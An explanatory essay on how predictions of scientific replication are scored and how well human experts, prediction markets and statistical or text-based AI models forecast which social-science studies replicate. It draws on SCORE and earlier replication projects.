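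A common measure for judges who state probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. The all-knowing judge does best by saying 90% for each true claim and 2.5% for each false one. The average squared gap is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 for the true claims and about 0.024 for the false ones. The average of the two is 0.057, so even a judge who knows which claims are true does not score 0.

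Lower power raises that minimum quickly. The last column of the table gives the score of a judge who knows only the overall replication rate and states it for every claim.

| Power | Replication rate | Correct predictions, knowing the truth | Brier score, knowing the truth | Brier score, knowing only the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51% | 98% | 0.017 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 46% | 94% | 0.057 | 0.249 |
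| 80% | 41% | 89% | 0.092 | 0.242 |
| 65% | 34% | 81% | 0.126 | 0.224 |
| 50% | 26% | 74% | 0.137 | 0.194 |

The gap between a judge who knows everything and one who knows almost nothing is 0.19 at 90% power but only 0.10 at 65%. The smaller gap makes it harder to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Lower power also makes the "failed" labels much less reliable. About 9% of the claims that fail to replicate are true at 90% power, compared with about 26% at 65%. The "successful" labels are more reliable, with at least 96% belonging to true claims at both power levels.

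A judge can beat this ceiling if it also knows which true effects are large. Suppose the 65% is an average, with half of the true claims at 95% power and half at 35%. A judge that can tell them apart lowers its Brier score from 0.126 to about 0.081. This improvement comes from predicting each replication's power, since the judge already knew which claims were true.

The calculation covers only errors due to chance. Badly run replications would lower the ceiling further. A judge can also score worse for noticing a flaw that the original study and its replication share. For example, a judge that notices the tutor's role in the timetable study, and therefore gives the claim a low probability, loses points when the study replicates. To score well, it has to predict that the difference in marks will appear again, whatever the cause.

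Real replications also vary in design and power, so a single set of error rates is a simplification. Rubin's *Critical Metascience Roundup* summarises an argument by Berna Devezer and Erkan Buzbas that average replication rates across such different experiments have no stable scientific meaning. Replicating the same claims several times would measure label error directly, but SCORE did so for only 18 of its 274 claims.

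### Replicability and other signs of credibility

Replication, reproduction and robustness tests do not seem to measure one underlying quality. If they did, papers that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. SCORE ran all three kinds of test on its sample, and the results were only weakly correlated. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three measures. The figure for reproduction and robustness is probably inaccurate, because the organisers chose papers for robustness tests partly based on whether they had been successfully reproduced.

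The ranking of disciplines also depends on the measure. Economics had the lowest replication rate but nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%), while education had the highest replication rate but the lowest reproduction rate (25%). Though the samples are small, a difference is plausible because sharing data and code helps a reproduction succeed but doesn't make an effect real. Other possible signs of credibility were even less informative, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08 with the three measures.

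Human and machine predictions of replicability had a median correlation of 0.23 with the replication outcomes, with a range of −0.10 to 0.47. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 arises because replications sometimes give the wrong answer. In the earlier calculation, even a judge who knew exactly which claims are true would reach a correlation of only 0.88 with the outcomes if the replications had 90% power, and 0.66 if they had 65%. Most of the shortfall remains when the predictions are compared with these limits instead of 1.

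The Center for Open Science concludes that no single indicator of credibility exists. A replication outcome is good evidence about whether a new study will find the same pattern, and developers can reasonably use it as the answer key for that question. But it isn't "ground truth" for research quality in general, because a judge could predict replications well and still fail to notice that nobody can reproduce an analysis or that a result has the wrong explanation.

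## How is a prediction of replication scored, and how many outcomes does a comparison need?

Researchers mostly grade predictions of replication by accuracy, AUC and the Brier score. These scores can rank the same judges differently. For example, suppose a judge states a probability of replication for each of eight claims, and four of the claims then replicate.

| Claim | Judge's probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
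|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Replicated | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | Replicated | 0.01 |
| C | 70% | Replicated | 0.09 |
| D | 70% | Failed | 0.49 |
| E | 40% | Replicated | 0.36 |
| F | 40% | Failed | 0.16 |
| G | 20% | Failed | 0.04 |
| H | 20% | Failed | 0.04 |

### Three scores for the same predictions

**Accuracy** is the share of predictions that are correct. A probability of 50% or more usually counts as a prediction of success. The judge is wrong about D and E, so its accuracy is 6/8, or 75%. Accuracy doesn't measure confidence, since 51% and 99% count as the same prediction. It also depends on how many claims replicate. In the 2015 psychology project, where 36% of claims replicated, a judge who predicted failure every time would have been right 64% of the time.

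**AUC = (correctly ranked pairs + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs**, where each pair has one claim that replicated and one that failed. There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The judge rated A and B above all four failed claims, which gives 8 correct pairs. C ranks above F, G and H and ties with D, which adds 3.5. E ranks above G and H, ties with F and falls below D, which adds 2.5. The AUC is therefore 14/16, or 0.875, where guessing would give 0.5. Only the order matters, so halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged. AUC therefore suits a funder deciding which claims to test again first, but not someone who needs to know whether the best claim has a 90% or a 45% chance of replicating.

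The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across all claims, where p is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 or 0). The squared gaps in the table add up to 1.20 for the eight claims, so the score is 1.20/8 = 0.15.

The Center for Open Science ranks the teams in its competition by Brier score.

### Why honest probabilities score best

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Suppose a judge believes that a claim has a 70% chance of replicating. If it states a probability p, its expected score is 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p², which is 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 50% and 0.30 if it says 100%.

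The same holds for any belief q, because the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term doesn't depend on the reported probability p, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

The average absolute gap looks very similar but rewards exaggeration. A judge who believes a study has a 70% chance of replicating can expect a gap of 0.42 if it reports 70%, but only 0.30 if it reports 100%. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) used the absolute gap to compare prediction markets with surveys of the same experts. The market prices were further from 50% than the average survey answers, and more extreme forecasts tend to lower the absolute gap of any forecaster who is right more often than wrong.

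Even a proper scoring rule guarantees honest predictions only from a judge who wants the best expected score. A team competing for one of three prizes may do better by reporting probabilities more extreme than it believes, since finishing last is no worse than finishing fourth. The Center for Open Science paid prizes to the top three teams and let each team submit up to three sets of predictions, counting only the best.

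### How a good ranking can lose to a constant 50%

The Brier score splits into three parts:

**Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error**

Uncertainty equals b(1 − b), where b is the replication rate. It is largest, at 0.25, when half of the claims replicate, as in the example.

The other two parts come from grouping the claims by the probability the judge gave them. The replication rates in the four groups are 100% (A and B), 50% (C and D), 50% (E and F) and 0% (G and H). Resolution is the average squared distance between these rates and the overall rate of 50%, or (0.5² + 0² + 0² + 0.5²)/4 = 0.125. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the judge's probability for that group, or (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2²)/4 = 0.025. Combining all three parts gives 0.25 − 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.15, the same score as before.

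Now take an optimist who puts the claims in the same order but says 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% for the four groups.

| Judge | Accuracy | AUC | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 75% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Optimist | 50% | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.311 |
| Always says 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The optimist knows as much as the original judge about which claims are stronger, but scores worse than someone who says 50% every time. AI systems have this problem too. In the third round of the Center for Open Science competition, 61% of the claims that the teams rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest, but 7 of the 15 teams scored worse than 0.25.

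Good calibration is not enough without resolution. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, point out that predicting 30% for every claim is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them replicate, but doesn't tell us which ones will. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor resolution, because an analyst can use past outcomes to correct calibration but can't add resolution that way. With enough outcomes, for example, the analyst can learn that claims an optimistic forecaster rates at 80% replicate about 50% of the time, and lower those predictions to match, provided that the next set of claims has a similar replication rate.

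Judges give many different probabilities, so analysts group the predictions into bins, often 10 percentage points wide. With 41 claims, as in the third round, a bin holds about four of a team's predictions on average. The replication rate among four claims depends mostly on chance, so any estimate of one team's calibration from so few is very rough.

### What 0.25 and 0.20 mean

A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes, because every squared gap is 0.5². The Center for Open Science uses this score as its baseline for a judge who knows nothing about the claims. It also compared teams with random numbers between 0 and 1, which score about 0.33 on average, so such a judge does better to say 50% than to pick a number at random.

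Someone who knew the overall replication rate could beat 0.25 without reading any papers, by stating that rate for every claim. At SCORE's rate of 55%, the gain is negligible (0.2475), but stating 36% for every claim in the 2015 psychology project would have scored 0.23. A judge that scored 0.24 on those claims would have beaten the usual baseline but done worse than someone who stated 36% every time. Nobody knows the replication rate of a new set of claims in advance, so 50% is a reasonable default, but the score for stating the actual rate is worth reporting alongside it.

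The Center for Open Science set a stricter target. It wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it treats automated prediction as a viable way to evaluate research. It chose 0.20 because that is a 20% improvement on 0.25. A well-calibrated judge would score about 0.20 by splitting the claims into two halves, one in which 72% replicate and one in which 28% do.

The target is a round number, and whether a judge that meets it is useful depends on what it is used for. Such a judge would help a funder decide which claims to test again, but more than a quarter of the claims it favoured would still fail to replicate. The target is also harder to meet than "20%" suggests, because errors in the replication outcomes make a score of 0 unattainable.

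### How much of a score is luck

A judge's score depends partly on which claims researchers happened to replicate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set and reporting the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation. For an accuracy a measured on n claims, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n).

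*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked SCORE's human forecasts against 37 replication outcomes. With 37 outcomes, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 89%. The New York Times reports a check of expert predictions against 132 SCORE replications. With 132 outcomes, the standard error falls to about 4 points and the interval narrows to 68% to 82%. An AUC of 0.75 is similarly imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.08 for 37 outcomes and 0.04 for 132.

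Brier scores vary as well. The judge who says 72% or 28% has a long-run score of 0.20, but would typically score between 0.14 and 0.26 on 41 claims, and between 0.17 and 0.23 on 130.

These formulas assume that the claims are independent. When several come from one paper, a judge who misreads the paper may get them all wrong. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. SCORE's 274 claims come from 164 papers, so in the worst case they are only as informative as 164 independent claims.

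### Comparing two judges on the same claims

Suppose an AI system and a group of experts each predict the outcomes of the same 130 claims.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 80 | 20 |
| **AI wrong** | 10 | 20 |

The AI is right on 100 of the 130 claims (77%) and the experts on 90 (69%). They make the same prediction on 100 claims, which therefore cannot show who is better. The evidence comes only from the 30 claims on which they disagree, where the AI is right on 20 and the experts on 10.

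A sign test calculates how often a split at least that uneven would occur if the AI and the reviewers were equally good and each disagreement were like a coin toss. A split of 20–10 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur about 10% of the time (p = 0.10). With three times as many claims and the same proportions, the AI would win 60 of 90 disagreements, and p would fall to about 0.002.

A p-value of 0.10 does not show that the judges are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's advantage runs from about zero to 16 percentage points. If the true advantage were the 8 points observed here, a test with 130 claims would detect it less than half the time. A test would need about 300 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

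Comparing the two overall accuracies as if they came from separate sets of claims wastes information. In this example it would give p = 0.16 instead of 0.10. In *Predicting replicability*, the markets were right on 75 of 103 claims and the surveys on 68, and a test that ignored the pairing gave p = 0.29. The counts that Gordon and colleagues report imply that the two methods disagreed on only 11 claims, and that the markets were right on 9 of them. A sign test on those 11 gives p = 0.07, which is more suggestive but rests on very few claims.

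Probabilities provide more evidence than yes-or-no predictions because they distinguish a judge who says 90% from one who says 55%, though both predict success. To compare two judges' Brier scores, an analyst takes each judge's squared gap between probability and outcome, subtracts one from the other for each claim, and checks whether the average difference is large compared with its standard error. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, the analyst needs about 125 claims for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the Brier scores, and nearly 800 for a difference of 0.02. That standard deviation is plausible for judges whose probabilities are typically 20 points apart.

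Vu and Faridani write that their statistical model outperforms prediction markets, with a Brier score of 0.216 against 0.220 over 70 claims. With so few claims, a gap of 0.004 would be statistically significant only if the model and the markets gave almost the same probability for every claim. They clearly did not, because the model scored better than the markets in economics and worse in social science. The data are at least as consistent with equal accuracy as with the model being more accurate. Equal accuracy would still be notable, because the model uses only the original studies' test statistics.

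### What existing sets of outcomes can show

The table shows the same calculation for sets of different sizes. The last column gives the true difference in accuracy that a paired comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting, assuming the judges disagree on 23% of claims, as in the example. These values are approximate for the smallest sets.

| Set of outcomes | Claims | Standard error of a 75% accuracy | Detectable difference |
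|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small test set | 30 | 8 points | 22 points |
| SCORE human forecasts | 37 | 7 points | 20 points |
| Competition, third round | 41 | 7 points | 19 points |
| Competition, second round | 130 | 4 points | 11 points |
| All SCORE replications | 274 | 3 points | 8 points |
| Eight main projects together | About 560 | 2 points | 6 points |

With 30 to 40 outcomes, we could conclude that one judge is better than another only if it was right in nearly every case where they disagreed. Sets of this size can show that a judge does better than guessing, but can rarely separate two competent judges. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes, with a confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.69, so the markets might have been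 almost useless or very good.

Splitting a small test set by field leaves too few outcomes to compare judges within each field. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 outcomes and kept 30 for testing, five in each of six fields. They report that markets combining people and programs matched or beat markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education. With five claims per field, even winning all five comparisons would give p = 0.06, so those exceptions could easily be chance.

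Pooling every available outcome would help, but most are public, and a recent AI model may have been trained on them. Because new replications cost far more than new predictions, organisers could save money by collecting both judges' predictions for several hundred claims and replicating only those on which the judges disagree. In the larger version of the example, 90 replications would give the same sign test as 390. The 90 would show which judge is better on those claims, but not how often either is right overall.

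## How well do human experts predict which studies will replicate?

Groups of researchers usually predict between 60% and 75% of replication outcomes correctly, although single projects range from 30% to 86%. In SCORE, which collected by far the most forecasts, the typical AUC was 0.76.

### Surveys

The simplest way to collect forecasts is a survey. Each participant reads about a claim and states the probability that it will replicate, and the organisers average the answers.

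Organisers can pay participants for accuracy once the replications are finished, but SCORE planned to replicate only about 5% of its claims. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes how SCORE's Replication Markets team rewarded survey answers without waiting for outcomes. The team used the other participants' answers as a rough substitute for the outcome, estimated how inaccurate that substitute was likely to be, and corrected each person's score accordingly. Participants could otherwise gain by guessing what everyone else would say, but the correction means they can expect the best score by stating what they believe.

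### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, participants trade contracts that pay 1 point if a claim replicates and nothing if it fails. Someone who believes the claim has a 70% chance of replicating should buy the contract when its price is below 0.70 points and sell when it is above. Trading moves the price towards a value that combines the participants' beliefs.

A market on one replication may have only about 50 traders, so a buyer could wait a long time for a seller. Organisers therefore use an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade at a price set by a formula. The usual formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If the market opens at 0.50 and traders have since bought q contracts, then:

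**Price = e^(q/b) ÷ (1 + e^(q/b))**

**Total paid so far = b × ln[(1 + e^(q/b)) ÷ 2]**

The organisers choose the liquidity, b, which controls how much each purchase moves the price. Suppose b is 100 and the first trader buys 50 contracts. Since e^0.5 is about 1.649, the trader pays 100 × ln(2.649/2), or about 28 points, and the price rises to 1.649/2.649, or about 0.62. The contracts cost 0.56 each on average because the price rises during the purchase. If the claim replicates, the trader receives 50 points, a profit of 22. If it fails, the trader loses the 28. If b were 1,000, the same purchase would move the price only to about 0.51.

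The formula rewards honesty for the same reason that the Brier score does. A trader who believes that the claim has a 70% chance of replicating expects the largest profit from buying until the price reaches 0.70:

| Contracts bought | Cost | New price | Expected profit at a belief of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 0.62 | 6.9 |
| 85 | 51 | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| 150 | 101 | 0.82 | 4.2 |

Participants in SCORE's opening markets had 100 points to spread over 12 questions, so they could not move every price as far as they wanted. Those markets also used 2 instead of e as the base of the formula, so the 50 contracts would cost about 27 points and move the price to 0.59. Gordon and colleagues note that traders in earlier markets revealed most of their information within about two days, after which prices mainly fluctuated. The team therefore averaged prices over the second half of the trading period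 instead of using the final price.

### Structured group discussion

SCORE's other human team, repliCATS, used the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Each member of a small group reads the paper and the claim. Members then privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the probability of replication, with their reasons.
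2. The members see one another's estimates and reasons, and discuss them.
3. Each member privately gives a revised set of estimates.
4. The organisers combine the revised estimates with a formula.

The members never have to agree on a number. According to *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, this is meant to limit groupthink while still letting people correct misunderstandings and hear arguments they had missed. The formula in the last step can be a plain average or a statistical model that accounts for the paper's sample size and effect size. The *repliCATS-SCORE* dataset includes group forecasts from 38 formulas.

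### Forecasts for the first 103 replications

Anna Dreber, an economist at the Stockholm School of Economics, and her colleagues ran the first markets of this kind in 2012 and 2014. They covered 41 studies from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology. If a price above 50% counts as a prediction that a study will replicate, and a price below 50% as a prediction that it won't, the market prices were correct for 71% of the studies. Researchers then ran similar markets for the experimental economics project, Many Labs 2 and the Social Sciences Replication Project. In each case, participants answered a survey before trading.

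A later analysis pooled the 103 claims that had both kinds of forecast. The table also shows the score someone would get by knowing which outcome was more common in each project and always predicting it.

| Project | Claims | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right | Always predicting the commoner outcome | Average market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% | 0.56 |
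| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% | 0.75 |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% | 0.64 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% | 0.63 |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 60% | 0.63 |

Forecasts for the *Nature* and *Science* experiments were very accurate, but in economics neither the markets nor the surveys did better than predicting that all 18 claims would replicate. Each project covered few claims, so some of this variation is probably luck, and the pooled 73% is a better guide.

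The experts were also too optimistic. The average market price was 14 points above the share of claims that replicated, and the average survey answer was 12 points above it. As a result, low prices predicted failure much better than high prices predicted success. Of the 31 claims priced below 0.50, 28 (90%) failed to replicate, but of the 72 priced higher, only 47 (65%) replicated. Some of the other 25 may have been true claims that the replications were too small to confirm, particularly in the psychology and economics projects.

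### Three more recent tests

Holzmeister and colleagues tested whether market prices could help researchers choose which studies to replicate. In their market, 162 social scientists made 4,412 trades on 41 online experiments. The traders knew that the team would replicate only the experiments with the most extreme prices and two others chosen at random. The random picks gave every experiment some chance of being replicated, so traders had a reason to trade on all of them.

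Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. If high prices count as predictions of success and low prices as predictions of failure, 18 of the 24 predictions (75%) were correct. The traders would probably have done worse on the experiments with prices in between. They showed little of the earlier optimism, since the average price for the 26 experiments that were repeated was 0.585 and 54% of them succeeded.

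The COVID-19 study was a harder test because its 100 claims came from preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Groups of participants assessed the claims with the IDEA protocol, and replication teams completed 29 high-powered replications, of which 19 (66%) succeeded. Beginners classified 69% of these 29 claims correctly, slightly better than the 66% they would have scored by predicting success every time, and experienced participants did slightly worse than that baseline, at 61%.

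On average, experienced participants gave claims a 65% chance of replicating and beginners gave them 69%, both very close to the share that did replicate. But participants had little idea which claims would replicate. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.25 for the experienced group and 0.18 for the beginners, and with 29 outcomes neither is clearly different from zero.

In January 2026, Chandrashekar and colleagues published the results of markets and surveys on 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Students at the University of Hong Kong ran the replications, often with early-career researchers who later checked the analyses. The average market price was 0.70 and the average survey answer was 65%, but only 57% of the findings replicated. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, and survey answers had a correlation of 0.26 (confidence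 interval −0.12 to 0.58). Eight of the studies were unusually difficult to forecast because success depended on more than one test.

### SCORE's human forecasts

The two SCORE teams each assessed thousands of claims, far more than any earlier project. Replication Markets ran monthly rounds of about 300 claims, each round with a survey followed by a market, while repliCATS used group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues, checks both sets of forecasts against 37 high-powered, independent replications. Each score below is a median, with the range in brackets.

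| Method | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets (surveys and markets) | 0.76 (0.72 to 0.82) | 73% (68% to 76%) |
| repliCATS (group discussion) | 0.76 (0.68 to 0.81) | 68% (59% to 78%) |

The two methods ranked the claims equally well, and both did clearly better than guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. Their accuracy differed by about 2 of the 37 claims, far too few to show that either method is better.

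The ranges probably reflect different ways of combining the individual forecasts (repliCATS used 38). This explains why some accounts of SCORE give higher figures. The Center for Open Science announced success rates of 76% and 78% "by best performing metric", which match the top of each accuracy range. (Its announcement names repliCATS first, but in the paper's ranges, 78% is the figure for repliCATS and 76% is the figure for Replication Markets.) The medians are fairer, because the best of dozens of formulas tested on 37 outcomes has usually benefited from luck. For repliCATS, the median and best results differ by about four claims.

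The New York Times reports that the experts were correct on about three quarters of 132 replications, which is similar to their accuracy on the 37. Neither the newspaper nor the Center's announcement explains how the two sets relate. Perhaps the larger set includes replications with lower power, which the main check left out.

SCORE's forecasters also tried to predict replication rates for whole disciplines. In August 2019, before they saw any individual claims, 226 of them completed a survey about the project's overall rate and the rate in each field. Their average forecast for the overall rate was 49%, and the eventual rate by paper was 49.3%. Their forecasts for the disciplines were much worse:

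| Discipline | Average forecast, 2019 | Replicated, by paper |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 42.5% |
| Political science | 49% | 52.0% |
| Sociology and criminology | 45% | 51.1% |
| Marketing, management and related fields | 43% | 47.2% |
| Psychology | 42% | 49.0% |
| Education | 42% | 63.1% |

Forecasters expected economics to have the highest replication rate and education to do as badly as psychology, but economics had the lowest rate and education the highest. The differences between the actual rates could easily be due to chance, so the forecasters may have been wrong to expect large differences at all. Gordon and colleagues suggest that people based their expectations on earlier projects, in which economics had done better than psychology. Forecasters who said they were interested in economics were more optimistic about it than the others were, and no other field showed this pattern.

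### What separates good forecasters from poor ones?

Academic experience seems to matter little. In the COVID-19 study, the experienced participants were older, had published more and did better on a quiz about statistics and research methods, but their forecasts were no more accurate than the beginners'. A statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 points between the two groups' average individual accuracy before any discussion. The experienced group had experience of evaluating social science, but neither group specialised in the topics of all the papers, so the study doesn't show how well specialists would judge claims in their own narrow area.

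A study of cancer research recruited specialists because they had published work similar to the studies in question. They had written an average of about 90 papers each, but they were right only 30% of the time about whether experiments on mice would replicate. There were only five of these experiments and all of them failed to replicate, so the result mostly shows that the specialists were too optimistic, not whether they could tell a strong experiment from a weak one.

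Experts also did badly at predicting whether established theories would hold in a new setting, which is not strictly a question about replication. In a project with 22 such tests, surveys and prediction markets were both right only 50% of the time. A large sample, or another sign that an original result was solid, may be weak evidence that the theory behind it applies elsewhere.

Discussion probably makes experts' predictions more accurate. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), five groups of five people with relevant expertise assessed 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. The paper reports that the structured process improved accuracy overall, to a level comparable with the best prediction markets. It attributes the improvement to participants being able to get feedback from their group, share information and revise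 their estimates. In the COVID-19 study, beginners changed their estimates more than experienced participants did after talking to their group.

Practice with feedback might help more, but forecasters have rarely had it. Twardy (2021), who led Replication Markets, wrote that forecasters should be able to reach 80% to 90% accuracy, partly because people in the earlier markets couldn't learn from their mistakes. SCORE's markets did not reach that level, but they didn't properly test his idea, because the replication results arrived too late for forecasters to learn from them between rounds.

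### Laypeople

People without research training can also do better than guessing. Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020) is an interview with Suzanne Hoogeveen and Alexandra Sarafoglou, University of Amsterdam psychologists who tested this with Eric-Jan Wagenmakers. They asked 233 people, including online workers and first-year psychology students, to predict whether 27 findings from Many Labs 2 and the Social Sciences Replication Project would replicate.

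One group of participants read only a short description of each study and was right 59% of the time. The other group also saw how strong the original evidence was, for example "BF = 4.6, which qualifies as moderate evidence", and was right 67% of the time. A Bayes factor (BF) of 4.6 means that the data are 4.6 times as probable if the claimed effect exists as if it doesn't. The improvement suggests that forecasters without specialist knowledge can make good use of statistical evidence if someone explains it to them.

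For the same two replication projects, expert markets were right on 36 of 45 claims (80%) and expert surveys on 34 (76%). This suggests that experts predict replication better than laypeople, but the comparison is rough. The lay study used only some of these findings. It also scored individual yes-or-no answers, while the expert figures are for combined forecasts, in which individual errors partly cancel out. Finally, the laypeople read descriptions that researchers had written for them, so they did not have to work through a scientific paper.

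*Guess the Replication*, a 2026 online game from the Münster Center for Open Science, may soon make larger comparisons possible. Players see a study's title and abstract and guess whether it replicated. The game asks for their education and professional status, so the researchers could compare professors with students and people outside research. However, the outcomes are public, and the developers have to rely on players to admit looking them up.

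### Do markets beat a simple average?

If prediction markets are better than averaged survey answers, the advantage is small. Across the 103 pooled claims, outcomes correlated at 0.58 with market prices and 0.56 with average survey answers. The markets were right on seven more claims, which is suggestive but could be luck. In the economics project, the surveys had the higher correlation, at 0.52 compared with 0.30 for the markets. The markets did better on the 28 classic findings, but these are too few outcomes to settle the question.

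Prediction markets and surveys also produce very similar forecasts. Market prices and average survey answers had a correlation of about 0.84 across the pooled claims, and 0.96 in SCORE's opening round of questions about disciplines and years. This is unsurprising, since the same people often take part in both.

Any advantage of markets over surveys is harder to interpret because participants usually completed the survey first and traded afterwards. When they traded, they had a second chance to think about each claim and could see other people's opinions reflected in the price. The IDEA protocol provides both benefits without a market, through discussion and a second estimate. A fair test would compare a market with a second survey, taken after participants had seen the average answers from the first.

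A survey is also much easier to run than a market, which needs starting money for each participant, a market maker and enough people willing to trade on every claim. If the goal is only a rough forecast, both may take more effort than they are worth, because Vu and Faridani matched the accuracy of markets using little more than the original p-values.

### Why these results do not measure peer review

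The forecasters in these studies were groups of volunteers who answered one specific question, whether a particular claim would replicate, and the organisers combined their answers. In their usual work, peer reviewers instead assess a whole manuscript, and journals rarely ask them how likely its main claim is to replicate.

Forecasters also had information about the replication, which reviewers of a new manuscript usually can't have because no replication has been planned. Chandrashekar and colleagues gave participants the original article, a short summary and the registered plan for the replication, and told them that the new study would have at least 95% power to detect the original effect. A forecaster who knows this can largely ignore the risk that the replication will miss a true effect of the reported size, and concentrate on whether the effect is real and how much the original study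 exaggerated it.

The volunteers were probably not typical reviewers either. Replication Markets recruited through mailing lists, Twitter and blogs. Of the 226 people who completed its first survey, 34% had been involved in a replication, 37% had taken part in a prediction market, and only 7.5% were senior in their careers. Their interest in replication might make them better forecasters than the average reviewer, but a journal can choose reviewers who know a paper's exact topic.

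Journals could make peer review more like forecasting replications. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* recommends that they borrow from the IDEA protocol, with a structured discussion between reviewers and a transparent way of combining their opinions. If reviewers also gave a private probability that the main claim would replicate, researchers could score reviewers directly against the results of later replications.

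## How well do AI systems predict which studies will replicate?

The best AI systems now predict replications about as well as earlier forecasters did on the same claims, but the typical system is less accurate and often too confident. A test that ended in January 2026 covered 130 claims with unpublished outcomes, and the median AUC was 0.66. SCORE's human forecasts had a median AUC of 0.76, but on far fewer claims.

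### Models trained on facts about the study

The early systems were statistical models that learned from past replication outcomes. In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) used 131 replications from four projects in psychology and economics, 56 of which had succeeded. For each one, they recorded facts about the original study, such as its sample size, effect size, p-value, number of authors and number of citations. They also recorded details of the replication that were known before it began, such as whether it would take place in the same country as the original.

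Their best model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. One tree might first split the studies by sample size, then split each group by whether the claim is about a single effect ("timetables raise marks") or an interaction ("timetables raise marks more for first-year students than for others"). Each tree uses a random selection of the recorded facts, so the trees make different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average.

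The team trained the model on 80% of the replications, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with many other splits. The model was right about 70% of the time, with an AUC of 0.77. Always predicting failure would have been right 57% of the time. The model recognised 80% of the failures but only 56% of the successes.

The original p-value, effect size and power mattered most for the predictions, and they contain largely the same information. A model that used only the p-value and effect size did somewhat worse than the full model. Only 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other claims. Altmejd and colleagues caution that detecting an interaction usually takes a larger sample, so some of those replications may have been too small. Leaving out all information about the replications themselves made no difference, probably because they had similar designs.

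Altmejd and colleagues then registered predictions for the 21 *Nature* and *Science* findings in the Social Sciences Replication Project before anyone had repeated the experiments. The model was right on 15 (71%), which is close to its earlier accuracy, but predicting success every time would have been right on 13. The prediction market was right on 18. The average gap between probability and outcome, a measure that favours confident forecasts, was 0.43 for the model, 0.35 for the survey of experts and 0.30 for the market. The model had done slightly better than markets on 55 of the older studies, so neither is clearly superior on this evidence.

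The model was cheap to run, and Altmejd and colleagues suggested that journals could use it to decide when to ask for a replication before publication. They expected researchers to adapt to it. For example, longer papers replicated less often, so authors might shorten their papers without improving the research, and length would stop predicting replication.

### Models trained on the paper's words

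In 2020, Yang, Youyou and Uzzi instead trained a model on the text of the papers. The model used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. An earlier account, *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019), describes training on 96 studies that other researchers had repeated and testing on 317 more from various disciplines. Yang reported that the model predicted replicability better than statistics and individual reviewers did. *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (Gelman, Clark and colleagues, 2021) puts the 2020 model's accuracy at 69%, almost the same as for the model trained on study features.

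In 2023, Youyou and colleagues used a text-based model to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 psychology papers. According to Chakravorti and colleagues' summary, the estimates varied considerably between subfields and research methods. A university announcement on Medical Xpress, *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023), suggested that the findings could help researchers assess their own work before submitting it and help train peer reviewers.

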